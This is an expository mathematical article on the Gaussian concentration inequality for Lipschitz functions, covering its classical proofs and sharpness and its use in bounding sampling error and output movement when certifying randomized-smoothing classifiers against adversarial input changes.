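# Gaussian concentration for Lipschitz functions and its use in certifying smoothed predictions

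## Smoothed predictions and the two distances a certificate must bound

Gaussian concentration says that if a function of many independent, normally distributed random numbers changes slowly everywhere, its value at a random point is usually close to its average. The chance of a large deviation falls as fast as the tail of a bell curve, no matter how many random numbers there are. Probabilists have known the theorem since the 1970s. More recently, machine learning researchers have used it to study randomized smoothing, which replaces a model's output with the average of its outputs over noisy copies of the input. This average changes slowly as the input changes, so one can prove that small changes to the input don't change the prediction.

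### Adversarial changes and certificates

Such proofs are needed because many trained networks change their predicted class when an image is altered too slightly to see. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Larger inputs seem to be more vulnerable. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes and attacked classifiers at each size. Attacks needed less distortion at higher resolutions. They leave open whether the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or the design of the networks is responsible.

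A certificate can show that a prediction is safe, which a failed attack cannot, since the search may only have been too weak. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) defines a certificate as a yes-or-no rule, where a yes implies that the prediction is the same at every input within a stated distance. A no does not imply that an attack exists, and a yes does not imply that the prediction is right. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, points out that a model that is confidently wrong at an input may be certified to stay wrong all around it.

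The guarantee holds for every input change δ whose Euclidean length ‖δ‖ is at most R, the certified radius. Requiring an identical prediction is too strict for a model that outputs a number, such as a steering angle. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, instead require the output to stay within a tolerance ε for every change with ‖δ‖ ≤ R.

The simplest certificates need the model's Lipschitz constant and its margin. The Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y, which makes it the steepest slope the function has anywhere. The margin is the gap between the highest class score and the runner-up. If the whole vector of scores has Lipschitz constant L, an input change δ can narrow the gap between two scores by at most √2·L‖δ‖, so the prediction holds as long as ‖δ‖ is below margin/(√2·L). Delattre,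 Araujo and colleagues (2023) start from this rule in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, but note that computing L exactly for common networks is NP-hard. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives an upper bound that is easy to compute, but according to Brau and colleagues it is typically far too large, and the certified radius shrinks in proportion.

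### The smoothed output and its estimate

Randomized smoothing needs no knowledge of L. Let f be the base model, the original model before any averaging, and let its output be a single number. That number might be the score of one class, or 1 if the model votes for the class and 0 if it does not. Draw a noise vector e whose coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation σ, in symbols e ~ N(0, σ²I). The smoothed output is the exact average

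g(x) = E f(x + e).

The output variance C is the variance of f(x + e) at the given x. Smoothing works because the distribution of noisy copies of x overlaps heavily with that of a nearby point x + δ, so the averages of f over the two distributions cannot differ much even if f itself jumps.

For a neural network, nobody can compute g(x) exactly, so one estimates it by averaging the base model's outputs over n noisy copies of x. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a procedure based on this idea for classifiers. It runs the base model on 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then on 100,000 fresh copies. From the share of these votes that go to the guessed class, it computes a lower confidence limit on the true share. If the limit exceeds one half, the procedure returns the class and a radius, whose formula a later section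 derives. Otherwise it abstains.

The result can be wrong because the noisy copies may be unrepresentative. The risk α is the probability, over the sampled noise, that a stated certificate is false. Cohen and colleagues set it to 0.001. When the confidence limit is correct, no attack inside the radius changes the smoothed prediction, so α is not the fraction of attacks that succeed.

This sampling takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026), a paper on more efficient certification, puts certifying 50,000 images from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, at over 1,500 GPU-hours with up to 100,000 samples per image. Zargarbashi and colleagues use about 2,000 model runs per input and still consider that too much for many deployments.

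In the usual threat model, the attacker knows the model's parameters and the clean input x but chooses the perturbation δ before the defender draws the noise, which is fresh for every query. The defender sees only x + δ, which is enough because Euclidean distance is symmetric. If x lies within R of x + δ, a certificate of radius R at x + δ covers x.

### Sampling error and movement

Such a certificate must bound two distances. The first is the sampling error, the distance between the average of n noisy outputs and the exact smoothed output g(x). The second is the movement, |g(x + δ) − g(x)|, which is how much the exact smoothed output changes when the input changes by δ.

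A linear model shows how differently they behave. Suppose the input has 10,000 coordinates, f(x) is their sum divided by 100, and the prediction is "yes" when the output is positive. Then L = 1. Take an input with f(x) = 0.3 and noise level σ = 0.5. The noise shifts the output by a Gaussian amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, so g(x) = 0.3 and C = 0.25. The average of 100 noisy outputs has a standard deviation of 0.05 around g(x). This drops to 0.005 with 10,000 outputs and 0.0005 with a million.

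Suppose an adversary subtracts 0.004 from every coordinate. This change has length 0.4 and lowers g from 0.3 to −0.1, which flips the prediction. The drop is 0.4 however many copies the defender averages, because more copies only make the estimate of the shifted output more accurate.

The two distances also interact near the edge of the certified region. The adversary can bring g down to 0.001 with a change of length 0.299. The exact smoothed prediction is still "yes", but we can hardly distinguish 0.001 from zero by averaging over 10,000 copies. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary inside the radius can make the sampling procedure abstain at a high rate, though it cannot change the smoothed prediction.

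In this example, a random change of length 0.4 typically moves the output by 0.004. That is a hundredth of what the adversary achieved, and 100 is the square root of the number of coordinates. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, for linear classifiers in d dimensions, a change in a random direction must be √d times as long as the worst-case change to alter the prediction, up to constants and with high probability. The result extends to curved decision boundaries if the curvature is small.

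For this reason a tail bound for random noise is not by itself a guarantee against an adversary. The bound limits the probability that noise moves f(x + e) far from its mean. Damaging points can still lie very close to x if they are rare, and an adversary does not pick points at random. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared attacks with random noise on ResNet50, a widely used image network. They found attacks on 94.2% of the ImageNet images they tried. They then applied 2,000 random perturbations to each of these vulnerable images, up to ten times as long as the smallest attack they had found. Only 2.5% of the vulnerable images changed class under at least one of these perturbations.

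Their explanation starts from a flat decision boundary at distance a from the input. A perturbation drawn uniformly from a ball of radius b ≥ a crosses the boundary with probability at most ½(1 − a²/b²)^(d/2), which shrinks exponentially with d. This model gets the direction of the effect right, but it is crude. For CIFAR-10 images, with d = 3,072 and b = 10a, the formula implies that 2,000 random tries would succeed on at most about one image in 5,000. In the experiment, they succeeded on about 41% of the vulnerable test images (the median over a set of two-class problems). Either the real boundaries bend towards the input or the attacks missed closer points across the boundary.

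Sutton and colleagues infer that methods which use random noise to certify robustness may need exponentially many samples. This objection is fair against searching for attacks on f with noise of a fixed total length, but much weaker against smoothing, where the noise has a fixed size per coordinate and so its length grows like σ√d. In the linear example the length is about 50, and 27% of the noisy copies give a negative output. The certificate also concerns g, not f. It requires a bound on how much g changes that holds for every δ up to the stated size, and deriving such a bound from a tail bound takes a further argument.

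### Sub-Gaussian tails

For the sampling error, on the other hand, a tail bound is exactly the right tool. The standard one rests on the moment generating function, the expectation E exp(λ(X − EX)) regarded as a function of λ. A random variable X is sub-Gaussian with constant s if

log E exp(λ(X − EX)) ≤ λ²s²/2 for every real λ.

A Gaussian with standard deviation s satisfies this with equality, so the condition amounts to a comparison with a Gaussian.

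The route from this condition to a tail probability is the Chernoff step. It uses Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative variable Y exceeds a level a > 0 with probability at most EY/a. For any λ > 0, the event X − EX ≥ t is the same as the event exp(λ(X − EX)) ≥ exp(λt). Hence

P(X − EX ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λt) · E exp(λ(X − EX)) ≤ exp(λ²s²/2 − λt).

The left side does not involve λ, so one may choose the λ that makes the right side smallest. That is λ = t/s², and the result is

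P(X − EX ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2s²)).

The same argument applied to −X covers deviations in the other direction.

The moment generating function of a sum of independent variables is the product of their separate moment generating functions, so the mean of n independent copies is sub-Gaussian with constant s/√n. In the linear example s = 0.5. With 10,000 copies and a risk of α = 0.001, the average lies within 0.0195 of g(x). If the average is 0.31, then g(x) is at least 0.2905, and since L = 1 the certified radius is 0.29. More copies would bring the certified radius closer to the true value of 0.3, which is the limit of what sampling can achieve.

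s² is never below the variance and can be much larger, so the variance cannot in general replace it, even though the variance is easier to estimate from samples. Arbel, Marchal and Nguyen (2019), in *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables*, give a short proof of the lower bound. Let K(λ) be the logarithm of the moment generating function of the centred variable. The sub-Gaussian condition requires s² ≥ 2K(λ)/λ² for every nonzero λ. For small λ, the moment generating function is 1 + λ²Var(X)/2 plus smaller terms, because the centred variable has mean zero and the first-order term vanishes. So 2K(λ)/λ² tends to Var(X) as λ goes to zero, and s² cannot be below that limit.

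The smallest s² equals the variance for a Gaussian and for a fair coin. The two differ for any skewed distribution, and they can differ for a symmetric one. Atouani, Marchal and Arbel (2025) studied a symmetric example in *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for 3-mass distributions*, a variable that takes the values −1 and 1 with probability p each and is otherwise zero. Its smallest s² equals its variance only when p is at least 1/6.

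For classifiers, the most important case is a vote, a variable that is 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise. Its smallest s² is (½ − μ)/ln(1/μ − 1). At μ = 0.001, this is about 0.072, or about 72 times the variance of about 0.001.

Without such extra information, the variance gives only Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability of a deviation of t or more by Var(X)/t². UBC's course notes *3 concentration* give an example where this bound is exact. Let X be 0 with probability 0.999 and otherwise √1000 or −√1000 with equal probability. Its variance is 1, but X is about 32 standard deviations from its mean with probability 0.001. A Gaussian tail with s = 1 would put that probability below exp(−499).

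For a base model with Lipschitz constant L, the concentration theorem gives s = Lσ in any dimension. In the linear example, Lσ and the standard deviation √C are both 0.5, so either can go into the bound. They differ when a model is steep in some places and flat in others. For example, let u be the same sum divided by 100, let the output be the larger of zero and u − 2, and take an input with u = 0. The Lipschitz constant is still 1 and Lσ is still 0.5, but the noise lifts u above 2 only about three times in 100,000, and the standard deviation of the output is about 0.0009. The Lipschitz constant also overstates how far the smoothed output moves when the input changes. For an input change of length 0.4, it allows a movement of 0.4, but the smoothed output moves by less than 0.0001.

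The variance would describe this input far better. But it applies to only one input at one noise level, the defender has to estimate it from samples, and the vote example shows that it cannot simply replace s² in the exponential bound. The Lipschitz constant holds at every input and accounts for the rare steep places. When should a bound on sampling error or on movement use the Lipschitz constant, and when should it use the variance?

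## The concentration theorem and its proofs, from the 1970s

For a base model f with Lipschitz constant L and noise e ~ N(0, σ²I), the Gaussian concentration inequality is

P(f(x + e) − g(x) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2L²σ²)) for every t > 0.

The function −f has the same Lipschitz constant, so the bound also covers outputs that fall below g(x) by t or more. Adding the two probabilities gives the two-sided version,

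P(|f(x + e) − g(x)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2L²σ²)).

Both follow, by the Chernoff step, from the fact that f(x + e) is sub-Gaussian with constant s = Lσ. The noise level matters only through this product. If we write e = σz, where the coordinates of z are independent standard normal numbers, then f(x + σz) has Lipschitz constant Lσ as a function of z. So it is enough to prove the theorem for x = 0 and σ = 1 and then replace L with Lσ.

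The bound does not depend on the number of coordinates d. Two independent standard normal vectors typically lie about √(2d) apart. For d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 78, so a function with L = 1 may change by as much as 78 between them. But its values at the two points differ by at most 6 for 98% of pairs, according to the lecture notes *Concentration of Gaussian measure* (Tel Aviv University, 2005). To violate the bound, a function would have to increase steadily along the straight line between almost every typical pair of points. But many of these lines run through any one region in different directions, and a function has only one direction of steepest ascent at each point.

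### Half-spaces and the median

Probabilists first reached the theorem through geometry. Among all regions of the plane with a given area, a disk gains the least area when you add a border of width t. The Gaussian version of this problem replaces area with the probability that a standard normal vector in d dimensions lands in the set. The goal is to find which set, among all those with a given probability, gains the least probability when you add every point within distance t.

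Sudakov and Tsirelson (1974) and, independently, Borell (1975) proved that the answer is a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. They built on Paul Lévy's theorem for the surface of a sphere, where the extremal sets are round caps. The first d coordinates of a uniformly random point on a sphere of radius √N in N dimensions approach independent standard normal variables as N grows, and the caps become half-spaces in the limit.

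Write A_t for the set A enlarged by t, and Φ(u) for the probability that a standard normal number is at most u. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is then

P(z ∈ A_t) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(z ∈ A)) + t).

Half-spaces attain equality in every dimension, because their probability depends only on the coordinate perpendicular to the boundary. If a set has probability one half, its enlargement by 3 has probability at least Φ(3), or about 99.87%, whether d is 2 or 3,072.

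A tail bound for Lipschitz functions takes only one more step. Let m be a median of f(z), and let A be the set where f is at most m, which has probability at least one half. At any point within distance t/L of A, f is below m + t. So f(z) can reach m + t only outside the enlarged set, and

P(f(z) − m ≥ t) ≤ 1 − Φ(t/L).

The right side is exactly the tail of a Gaussian with standard deviation L. The Tel Aviv University notes give an equivalent statement that may be easier to picture. Any function of d standard normal numbers with Lipschitz constant 1 has the same distribution as some function of a single standard normal number, also with Lipschitz constant 1, so adding dimensions doesn't allow more spread.

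The smoothed output, however, is a mean rather than a median. In *Concentration inequalities*, Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart (2012) credit the version around the mean to Cirel'son, Ibragimov and Sudakov (1976), who used stochastic calculus in *Norms of Gaussian sample functions*. Cirel'son is another spelling of Tsirelson, of the isoperimetric theorem. A typical application is the maximum of many correlated Gaussian variables with mean zero, each with standard deviation at most σ. This maximum is a function of independent standard normal variables with Lipschitz constant at most σ, so it concentrates around its mean at scale σ, however many variables there are.

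One can also get from the median to the mean directly. Integrating the median bound over all t > 0 shows that the mean exceeds the median by at most L/√(2π), about 0.4L, and the same argument for −f shows that it falls short by no more than that. It follows that

P(f(z) − Ef(z) ≥ t) ≤ 1 − Φ(t/L − 0.4).

The bound obtained through the median is smaller than exp(−t²/(2L²)) until t reaches about 7.4L, where both are about 10⁻¹². The gain is modest at the probabilities people use. For a probability of 0.001, the exponential bound gives a deviation of 3.72L and the median bound gives 3.49L, which is 6% less. The exponential form is easier to handle, and its proof does not need the isoperimetric theorem.

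### Herbst's argument

A standard proof of the mean version starts from an inequality between the entropy of a function and its gradient, proved by Gross (1975). An argument attributed to Herbst turns this inequality into a bound on the moment generating function. Boucheron and colleagues trace the argument's first appearance in print to Davies and Simon in 1984.

For a nonnegative random variable Y, define the entropy

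Ent(Y) = E[Y log Y] − E[Y] log E[Y].

Because y log y is a convex function, the entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when Y is constant. In that respect it measures spread, as the variance does. Gross's result, the Gaussian logarithmic Sobolev inequality, is that for every continuously differentiable function u of a standard normal vector z,

Ent(u(z)²) ≤ 2 E‖∇u(z)‖².

The inequality follows from a similar one for coin flips. Take a function of n fair coins, each with value −1 or 1. The entropy of the function's square is at most half the expected sum of n squared changes, where each change is the effect of flipping one coin alone. Now let the function be u applied to the sum of the coins divided by √n. Flipping one coin moves this scaled sum by 2/√n and so changes u by about 2u′/√n. The n squared changes add up to about 4(u′)², and half of that is 2(u′)². As n grows, the distribution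 of the scaled sum approaches the standard normal, which proves the inequality in one dimension.

The one-dimensional inequality extends to d dimensions with the same constant. The entropy of a function of d independent coordinates is at most the sum of d expected entropies, each computed over one coordinate with the others fixed. The one-dimensional inequality bounds each of these by twice the expected square of the corresponding partial derivative, and the squared partial derivatives sum to ‖∇u‖².

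Herbst's idea was to choose u = exp(λf/2). Assume for now that f is differentiable, and subtract a constant so that Ef(z) = 0, which leaves all the slopes unchanged. Let λ > 0. By the chain rule, ∇u = (λ/2) exp(λf/2) ∇f, so ‖∇u‖² = (λ²/4) ‖∇f‖² exp(λf), and Gross's inequality becomes

Ent(exp(λf)) ≤ (λ²/2) E[‖∇f‖² exp(λf)].

Next comes the gradient step. Since f has Lipschitz constant L, its gradient has length at most L at every point, so

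(λ²/2) E[‖∇f‖² exp(λf)] ≤ (λ²L²/2) E exp(λf).

The proof uses L only in this line. Until then, the slope at each point is weighted by how likely the point is and how large exp(λf) is there, but this line keeps only the steepest slope.

The rest is calculus. Let M(λ) = E exp(λf) be the moment generating function. It is finite for every λ, because a Lipschitz function grows at most linearly and the Gaussian density falls faster than any exponential. Its derivative is M′(λ) = E[f exp(λf)], so the entropy of exp(λf) equals λM′(λ) − M(λ) log M(λ). The two inequalities above combine to

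λM′(λ) − M(λ) log M(λ) ≤ (λ²L²/2) M(λ).

Divide both sides by λ²M(λ). The left side becomes M′(λ)/(λM(λ)) − log M(λ)/λ², which is the derivative of log M(λ)/λ. Hence

d/dλ [log M(λ)/λ] ≤ L²/2.

As λ goes to zero, log M(λ)/λ tends to the mean of f, which is zero. Integrating from 0 to λ gives log M(λ)/λ ≤ λL²/2, or

log E exp(λf) ≤ λ²L²/2.

The same argument applied to −f covers negative λ, so f(z) is sub-Gaussian with constant L. The Chernoff step with λ = t/L² then gives P(f(z) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2L²)). Replacing L by Lσ gives the theorem for noise level σ.

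The proof assumed that f is differentiable, but many neural networks have kinks, for instance where a unit switches between zero and a positive output. To handle this, one replaces f(z) with its average over a small neighbourhood of z, weighted by a smooth bump of width ε. Averaging cannot make the function steeper, and it changes each value by at most a constant times Lε. One then proves the bound for the averaged function and lets ε go to zero.

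Textbooks often skip this step. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, worked it out in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every line of a proof. They formalised the whole proof, from the coin-flip inequality to the concentration theorem, in a library of about 30,000 lines that also covers other topics in statistical learning theory. The researchers planned the proofs and an AI coding agent wrote most of the formal steps, over roughly 500 hours of supervised work.

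### Two proofs without entropy

In the mid-1980s, Gilles Pisier found a shorter proof with help from Bernard Maurey, at the cost of a worse constant. It compares f(z) with f(y), where y is an independent copy of z. Jensen's inequality, by which the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, gives

E exp(λ(f(z) − Ef(z))) ≤ E exp(λ(f(z) − f(y))).

The path w(θ) = y cos θ + z sin θ runs from y to z as θ goes from 0 to π/2, and its velocity is w′(θ) = −y sin θ + z cos θ. For each fixed θ, the pair (w(θ), w′(θ)) is a rotation of the pair (y, z). Rotations do not change the distribution of a standard normal vector, so w(θ) and w′(θ) are again independent and standard normal. *From random matrices to systems of particles in interaction* (2025), a set of lecture notes, proves this by computing their joint covariance matrix.

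The difference f(z) − f(y) is the integral of ∇f(w(θ))·w′(θ) over the path. A second use of Jensen's inequality moves the average over θ outside the exponential, leaving the expectation of exp((π/2)λ ∇f(w)·w′) for each θ. Given w, the gradient is a fixed vector of length at most L and the velocity is still standard normal. Their product is therefore Gaussian with standard deviation at most L, and the expectation is at most exp(π²λ²L²/8). This makes f(z) sub-Gaussian with constant πL/2, about 1.57L, so that

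P(f(z) − Ef(z) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/(π²L²)).

A straight path from y to z would not work, because the position on the line is correlated with the direction of travel everywhere except at the midpoint. The line also passes inside the sphere near which typical points lie. Its midpoint is about √(d/2) from the origin, while y and z are about √d away.

The Tel Aviv University notes attribute the weaker constant to the length of the arc, which is π/2 times the radius. For a linear function, the square of the sub-Gaussian constant is too large by a factor of π²/4, or 2.47. A factor of 2 comes from introducing the second copy, since f(z) − f(y) has twice the variance of f(z), and the remaining 1.23 comes from the arc. With this constant, a defender who averages noisy outputs would need 2.47 times as many of them for the same guarantee. *On Gilles Pisier's approach to gaussian concentration, isoperimetry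 and Poincaré-type inequalities* (2023) notes that the logarithmic Sobolev inequality later removed the extra factor. Pisier's approach still has an advantage, which Fresen (2018) emphasises in *Variations and extensions of the Gaussian concentration inequality, Part I*. If the argument is stopped before the gradient step, it gives a bound that depends on the whole distribution of ‖∇f(z)‖.

It is also possible to keep the sharp constant without entropy. Houdré (2024), in *A Covariance Representation and an Elementary Proof of the Gaussian Concentration Inequality*, writes up a proof that Bobkov, Götze and Houdré published in 2001. For each α between 0 and 1, let z_α and y_α be standard normal vectors whose matching coordinates have correlation α, with all other pairs of coordinates independent. For two functions f and k with bounded gradients,

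E[f(z)k(z)] − E[f(z)]E[k(z)] = ∫₀¹ E[∇f(z_α)·∇k(y_α)] dα.

We can prove this identity by tracking E[f(z_α)k(y_α)] as α rises from 0 to 1. At α = 0 the vectors are independent, and the expectation is E[f(z)]E[k(z)]. At α = 1 they coincide, and it is E[f(z)k(z)]. The covariance is therefore the total change, so we only need to check that the integrand is the rate of change. For the waves f(z) = exp(i a·z) and k(z) = exp(i b·z), the expectation is exp(−‖a‖²/2 − ‖b‖²/2 − α a·b). Differentiating in α multiplies it by −a·b, and so does replacing f(z_α)k(y_α) with ∇f(z_α)·∇k(y_α). The identity then extends to sums of waves, and to other functions by approximation.

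Now let k = exp(λf) with λ > 0, and again take Ef(z) = 0. The left side of the identity is E[f exp(λf)] = M′(λ). On the right, the gradient of k is λ exp(λf)∇f, and the product of the two gradients of f is at most L². Since y_α has the same distribution as z for every α,

M′(λ) ≤ λL² M(λ).

Dividing by M(λ) and integrating gives log M(λ) ≤ λ²L²/2, as in Herbst's argument. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) also proves the theorem from the covariance identity.

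Houdré states the result for noise with any covariance matrix Σ. L² is then replaced by the largest value of ∇f·Σ∇f, which is at most L² times the largest eigenvalue of Σ. This matters if the noise is stronger in some pixels than in others, because a steep slope in a direction with little noise adds little to ∇f·Σ∇f. For standard normal noise, he also multiplies the tail bound by about 0.63L/t, which tightens it when t is larger than about 0.63L.

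### How sharp the bound is

These refinements cannot improve the exponent. The linear function f(z) = a·z, where a is a fixed vector of length L, has Lipschitz constant L. For this function, f(x + e) is Gaussian with mean g(x) and standard deviation Lσ, so no sub-Gaussian constant below Lσ can hold for all functions with Lipschitz constant L. The constant 2 in Gross's inequality cannot be smaller either, since Herbst's argument would then give a bound that linear functions violate.

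The linear function's tail is 1 − Φ(t/(Lσ)). For large t this is close to exp(−t²/(2L²σ²)) times Lσ/(t√(2π)), so a bound that holds for all Lipschitz functions can improve only the factor in front of the exponential. At t = 3Lσ, the one-sided bounds around the mean are as follows.

| Bound on P(f(x + e) − g(x) ≥ 3Lσ) | Value |
|---|---|
| Maurey–Pisier path | 0.161 |
| Herbst's argument, or the covariance identity | 0.0111 |
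| Isoperimetry, moved from median to mean | 0.0047 |
| Houdré's improved tail | 0.0023 |
| Exact value for a linear function | 0.00135 |

Curved functions can be far more concentrated than the theorem requires. One example is the length f(z) = ‖z‖ in dimension 3,072, which has L = 1 by the triangle inequality. The expected squared length is 3,072, and the mean length is about √3,072, or 55.4. The theorem implies that the length differs from its mean by 3 or more with probability at most 2 exp(−4.5), about 0.022. Smoothing noise with σ = 0.5 has half the mean length, about 27.7, and the same probability bound applies to a deviation of 1.5. Almost all noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image therefore lie in a thin shell around it.

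The shell is thinner than that. In high dimensions, √2(‖z‖ − √d) is close to a standard normal number, so the standard deviation of the length is about 0.71. The true probability of a deviation of 3 or more is about 0.00002, a thousandth of the bound. This gap comes from changes in the direction of the slope, not from flat regions, since the length function has slope 1 everywhere except at the origin. With k = f, the covariance identity gives the variance of f as an average of ∇f(z_α)·∇f(y_α). For the length function, this product is the cosine of the angle between z_α and y_α, which is close to α in high dimensions. Averaging α from 0 to 1 gives a variance of about one half, and hence a standard deviation of about 0.71. For a linear function, the gradient is constant, so the product and the variance both equal L².

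### Averages over n noise draws

The theorem so far concerns a single noisy output, while a defender averages n of them. Since the bound does not depend on the dimension, one can treat the whole average as a single function of all the noise. Join the n independent noise vectors e₁, …, eₙ into one vector with nd coordinates. The joined vector is again Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Let

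A(e₁, …, eₙ) = (f(x + e₁) + … + f(x + eₙ))/n.

Replace each eᵢ by another vector eᵢ′. Each output changes by at most L‖eᵢ − eᵢ′‖, so A changes by at most L/n times the sum of these n lengths. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most √n times the square root of the sum of squared lengths, and that square root is the length of the change in the joined vector. The average A therefore has Lipschitz constant at most L/√n. Its mean is g(x), and the theorem gives

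P(A − g(x) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−nt²/(2L²σ²)).

Multiplying n separate moment generating functions gives the same result. Applying the theorem to 10,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image together means working in about 31 million dimensions.

Setting the right side equal to the risk α and solving for t turns the bound into a confidence limit. Applied to −f, it shows that with probability at least 1 − α,

g(x) ≥ A − Lσ√(2 ln(1/α)/n).

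In the linear example with Lσ = 0.5, 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, the subtracted term is 0.0186. This is smaller than the 0.0195 from the two-sided bound because certifying that a score is high enough requires only a lower limit. Reducing the term to 0.001 takes about 3.5 million copies.

Joining the noise vectors also helps with statistics other than the average, such as the sample standard deviation of the n outputs, a natural estimate of √C. When the joined noise changes, the vector of n outputs moves by at most L times the size of that change. Subtracting the average from every entry cannot make that movement longer, and the sample standard deviation is the length of the resulting vector divided by √(n − 1). The standard deviation's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most L/√(n − 1), so it concentrates about as tightly as the average does, but around its own mean, which is at most √C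 and usually slightly below it.

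## Why the bound contains the Lipschitz constant and not the variance

The length function has a standard deviation of 0.71, but the concentration theorem can only treat it as if it were 1. For many functions the gap is far wider, and it is tempting to close it by putting the output variance C into the exponent. The Gaussian Poincaré inequality relates C to the slope of f:

C ≤ σ² E‖∇f(x + e)‖² ≤ σ²L².

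The first step follows from the covariance identity. For standard normal noise, this identity gives the variance as the average of E[∇f(z_α)·∇f(y_α)] over α. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, each expectation is at most E‖∇f(z)‖². Chatterjee (2008), in *Chaos, concentration, and multiple valleys*, finds the method in early work by Nash and in later papers by Chernoff and Chen.

The average squared slope bounds the variance. Delattre and colleagues use this to argue that a smoother base model makes the smoothed output easier to estimate, because a lower L forces C down. The tail bound, however, contains the largest slope, which the average cannot replace.

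### The average slope after reweighting

From here on, take x = 0 and σ = 1. Let K(λ) be the logarithm of the moment generating function of f(z) − Ef(z), and let

G(λ) = E[‖∇f(z)‖² exp(λf(z))] / E exp(λf(z)).

This is an average of the squared slope in which each point counts in proportion to exp(λf). Just before its gradient step, Herbst's argument has shown that the derivative of K(λ)/λ is at most G(λ)/2. Integrating from 0 to λ and multiplying by 2/λ gives

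2K(λ)/λ² ≤ (1/λ) ∫₀^λ G(u) du.

The left side is the smallest s² that works at this λ. As λ goes to zero, the left side tends to the variance and the right side tends to G(0), the ordinary average E‖∇f(z)‖². The Poincaré inequality is therefore the case λ = 0, where the weights are all equal.

A tail bound also needs the other values of λ, because the Chernoff step uses a larger λ for a larger deviation. As λ grows, the weights shift towards regions where f is large, even if noise almost never lands there. For f(z) = z, multiplying the bell curve by exp(λz) moves its centre from 0 to λ. At λ = 6 the average is mostly over points near 6, though a standard normal draw exceeds 6 only about once in a billion times.

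If f is steep in such a region, G(λ) can be close to L² while G(0) is tiny. Unless we know more about f, L² is the only bound on G(λ) that holds for every λ.

### A function that is almost always flat

Let f(z) = max(z − 3, 0), where z is a standard normal variable. Neural networks contain many units of this kind, called ReLUs, which output zero up to a threshold and then rise linearly. The Lipschitz constant of f is L = 1. f is above zero with probability 0.00135, so its average squared slope is also 0.00135. Its mean is 0.00038, its variance is 0.000203 and its standard deviation is 0.0143.

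The output exceeds its mean by 1 when z exceeds about 4, which has probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. A Gaussian tail with the function's own variance would give exp(−1/(2 × 0.000203)), or about e^(−2460), and putting the average squared slope in the exponent gives about e^(−370). Both are far below the actual probability, so neither is a valid bound. The theorem gives e^(−1/2), or 0.61, which is valid but about 19,000 times too large.

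No constant below 1 would work for every deviation. Since max(z − 3, 0) is never less than z − 3,

E exp(λf(z)) ≥ E exp(λ(z − 3)) = exp(λ²/2 − 3λ).

Subtracting the mean of f and taking logarithms gives K(λ) ≥ λ²/2 − 3.0004λ for positive λ, and so

2K(λ)/λ² ≥ 1 − 6.0008/λ.

The right side tends to 1 as λ grows, so s² cannot be less than 1. By the theorem, s = 1 is enough, so the best sub-Gaussian constant of this function is exactly 1. The same proof works for any threshold in place of 3, so the best constant stays at 1 even when we raise the threshold to make the variance as small as we like.

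The exact values show how the steep region takes over.

| λ | Reweighted average of the squared slope, G(λ) | Smallest s² that works at this λ |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.00135 | 0.000203 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.0016 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

At λ = 6, the steep region holds half the weight. For a deviation of 1, the best λ in the Chernoff step is about 5.8, so the bound for even this moderate deviation depends on slopes that barely affect the variance.

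### When the Lipschitz constant is too pessimistic

The maximum of many noise coordinates is a more extreme case than the length function. Let f(z) be the largest of d independent standard normal numbers. Its gradient has length 1 except at ties, so L and the average squared slope are both 1. Boucheron and Thomas (2012), in *Concentration inequalities for order statistics*, point out that the Poincaré inequality therefore gives only C ≤ 1, although the variance shrinks like 1/ln d. By a classical theorem that Tanguy (2015) recalls in *Some superconcentration inequalities for extrema of stationary Gaussian Processes*, √(2 ln d) times the centred maximum approaches a Gumbel variable, whose variance is π²/6. For large d the variance of the maximum is thus near π²/(12 ln d), which at d = 10⁶ is about 0.06, a standard deviation of 0.24.

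Again, the reason is that the gradient changes direction. In the covariance identity, the product ∇f(z_α)·∇f(y_α) is 1 if the same coordinate is the largest in both vectors, and 0 otherwise. So the variance is the probability that the same coordinate is largest in both, averaged over α from 0 to 1. Among a million coordinates, several are usually close to the maximum, and a small change in the noise often changes which one is largest.

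Chatterjee proves a version of this formula for correlated Gaussian variables. He calls the maximum superconcentrated if its variance is far below the largest variance of any single coordinate, and shows that this happens exactly when a small change in the noise tends to move the maximum to a coordinate nearly uncorrelated with the original one. He considers superconcentration typical of interesting examples, including models of magnets and polymers. The classical theorem gives only a worst-case bound for these examples because it ignores the correlations.

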